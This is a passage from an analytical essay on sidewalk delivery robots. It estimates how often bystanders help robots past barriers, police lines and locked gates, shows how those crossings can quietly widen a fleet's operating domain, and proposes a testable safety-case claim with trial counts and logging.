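The chance that people act is the only factor that has been tested in experiments, and even that varies widely. Harvard students who met the delivery robot alone let it in 76% of the time, but it spoke to them at their own front door. In the example, there would be 0.2 crossings a month if 2% of people acted when they met a silent robot beside a worksite, and 7.6 if 76% did.

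Averages taken from different places can also mislead. Suppose half the boundaries are doors, where people act 50% of the time and the robot then proceeds 20% of the time. The other half are police lines, where people act 10% of the time and the robot never proceeds. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.1, so the formula still gives 3. But the true figure is 5, because people help most at the boundaries where robots are most likely to proceed. A company should therefore calculate the figure separately for each kind of boundary.

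A stricter operator rule changes the last factor. Suppose operators may no longer drive through an opened boundary until someone in charge of it has confirmed that the robot may pass, and this cuts the chance of a wrongful crossing from 10% to 1%. Crossings fall from 3 a month to 0.3. However, the rule works only if the robot asks. Suppose that in 4% of openings the software sees free space and drives on by itself, and that an operator decides the rest. To give the original 10%, the operators must have been letting through about 6% of the cases they saw. If the rule cuts that share to a tenth, the overall chance is

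0.04 + 0.96 × 0.00625 ≈ 0.046

| Situation | Crossings a month | With ten times as many stops |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 3 | 30 |
| Strict rule, operator decides every case | 0.3 | 3 |
| Strict rule, robot drives on by itself in 4% of cases | 1.4 | 14 |

A tenfold increase in a fleet's size can cancel out a tenfold improvement in its operators, and fleets are growing at roughly that pace. If stops at boundaries had risen in line with Woowa's autonomous distance, the company would have needed to cut the chance of a crossing at each stop to less than a hundredth of its original level to keep the monthly number of crossings steady.

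The strict rule will also make the robot wait unnecessarily for confirmation when a site manager moves his own barrier, as will happen at some of the 30 openings.

New services could raise the number of stops faster than distance does. Lee reports that Woowa is exploring deliveries to individual doorsteps in apartment buildings. Its head of robotics, Kim Byung-oh, told 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, that robots can already use lifts and operate shared entrance doors, but that fitting the technology into real buildings is harder. A robot can get through an entrance by itself if it has permission to operate the door, but if it doesn't, or if the electronic link fails, it waits at the locked entrance as residents come home, much as Booth's robot did.

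### When the widening becomes systematic

Bystanders systematically widen a fleet's operating envelope when the crossings they help with are repeated, predictable and uncounted. Three crossings a month would not necessarily change what the fleet does, because each one adds a situation to the envelope for only a single trip, and the next robot to reach a similar barrier may turn back.

These crossings are repeated if the same kind of help takes robots past the same kind of boundary again and again. They are predictable if someone with the company's data could estimate how many to expect next month. They are uncounted if neither the safety case nor the published figures include them. The last condition matters most in practice, because once a company counts the crossings, it can decide either to prevent them or to test the robots in those places and add them to the design.

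Suppose the quickest route to a block of flats runs through a courtyard that is locked to keep strangers out, but the robot's route planner has no data on the lock's purpose. A resident who gets home at six holds the gate open for the robot every weekday. After a few weeks, the planner has recorded many successful trips through the courtyard and ranks that route first. The company shortens its promised delivery times to match. The service now depends on access to a private courtyard, which nobody decided the robots should enter, and on one resident's working hours.

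A map, a policy or a performance claim can make a crossing permanent in this way. Lee reports that Woowa's system updates its maps from data that robots collect on daily deliveries, including changes such as construction work. This should help robots avoid worksites, but it could also lead them to treat a closed footway as passable if one robot got through after somebody moved the barrier and the system recorded only the passage. Whether that happens depends on how Woowa filters the data.

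Streeter's article describes a more direct link between experience and policy. As its robots' abilities improve, Serve expands its operational design domain through a "continually learning" layer that analyses routes. The company also limits its robots to environments for which it has designed and validated them, so one lucky trip shouldn't be enough to expand the domain. But if validation relies on past trips, Serve needs to know which of them succeeded because a bystander helped.

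An operator's decision can also affect what robots do later. Coco Robotics' *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* describes models that the company is developing to learn from every human intervention, so that robots can anticipate what an operator would do. A company should usually want this, but if an operator drove under a raised tape, the recording would pair a picture of a raised tape with the command to go. One such example among thousands would probably have little effect. Repeated examples could make the software more likely to proceed without asking, and the operator rule would then apply to fewer cases.

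A company's share of orders delivered can include orders that arrived only because bystanders helped the robot. A city that relies on that figure may approve more robots for streets where people help less.

### A claim that a company could test

A safety case could deal with all this through a claim narrow enough to fail:

> When a bystander opens a boundary that has stopped a robot, or signals the robot to pass, it enters in fewer than 1 in 100 cases unless an operator has first confirmed with someone in charge of the boundary that it may.

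The company would first have to list the boundaries it means and show that the robot can detect them or has them marked on its map. Otherwise the robot might never stop, and the claim would be true only because it did not cover the dangerous cases.

Then it would need trials. Actors would lift tapes, slide barriers aside, hold doors and wave, with operators who didn't know which trips were tests. If the true rate of wrongful entry were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing none in n trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at

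n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

With no wrongful entries, 299 trials would support the claim with 95% confidence. With one wrongful entry, the company would need 473 trials. It would need a separate set of trials for each kind of boundary, since a robot that behaves well at plastic barriers may still follow a stranger through a door. A fleet with 30 openings a month would take ten months to collect 299 in ordinary service, even if every opening were at the same kind of boundary. Staged trials are quicker and put nobody in a real worksite.

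After launch, the company would log what stopped each robot, whether the obstacle moved while someone was near, and who approved continuing. Reviewers would check the log against a random sample of video. If the log listed 30 openings a month but included only 60% of those the reviewers found, a better estimate would be 50 a month. The share of openings that ended in a wrongful entry could serve as one of the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires. The company would set in advance the level at which it would stop relying on the claim.

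Finally, the company would have to show that it doesn't add a passage that a bystander opened to its maps, training data or evidence for new routes until someone has reviewed it.

A company might reasonably object that this is a lot of work for a slow machine that has so far done little harm at closures. It could start with police lines, fire scenes and worksites, where wrongful entry could do the most damage, and leave courtyard gates until it knew from its log how often residents open them.
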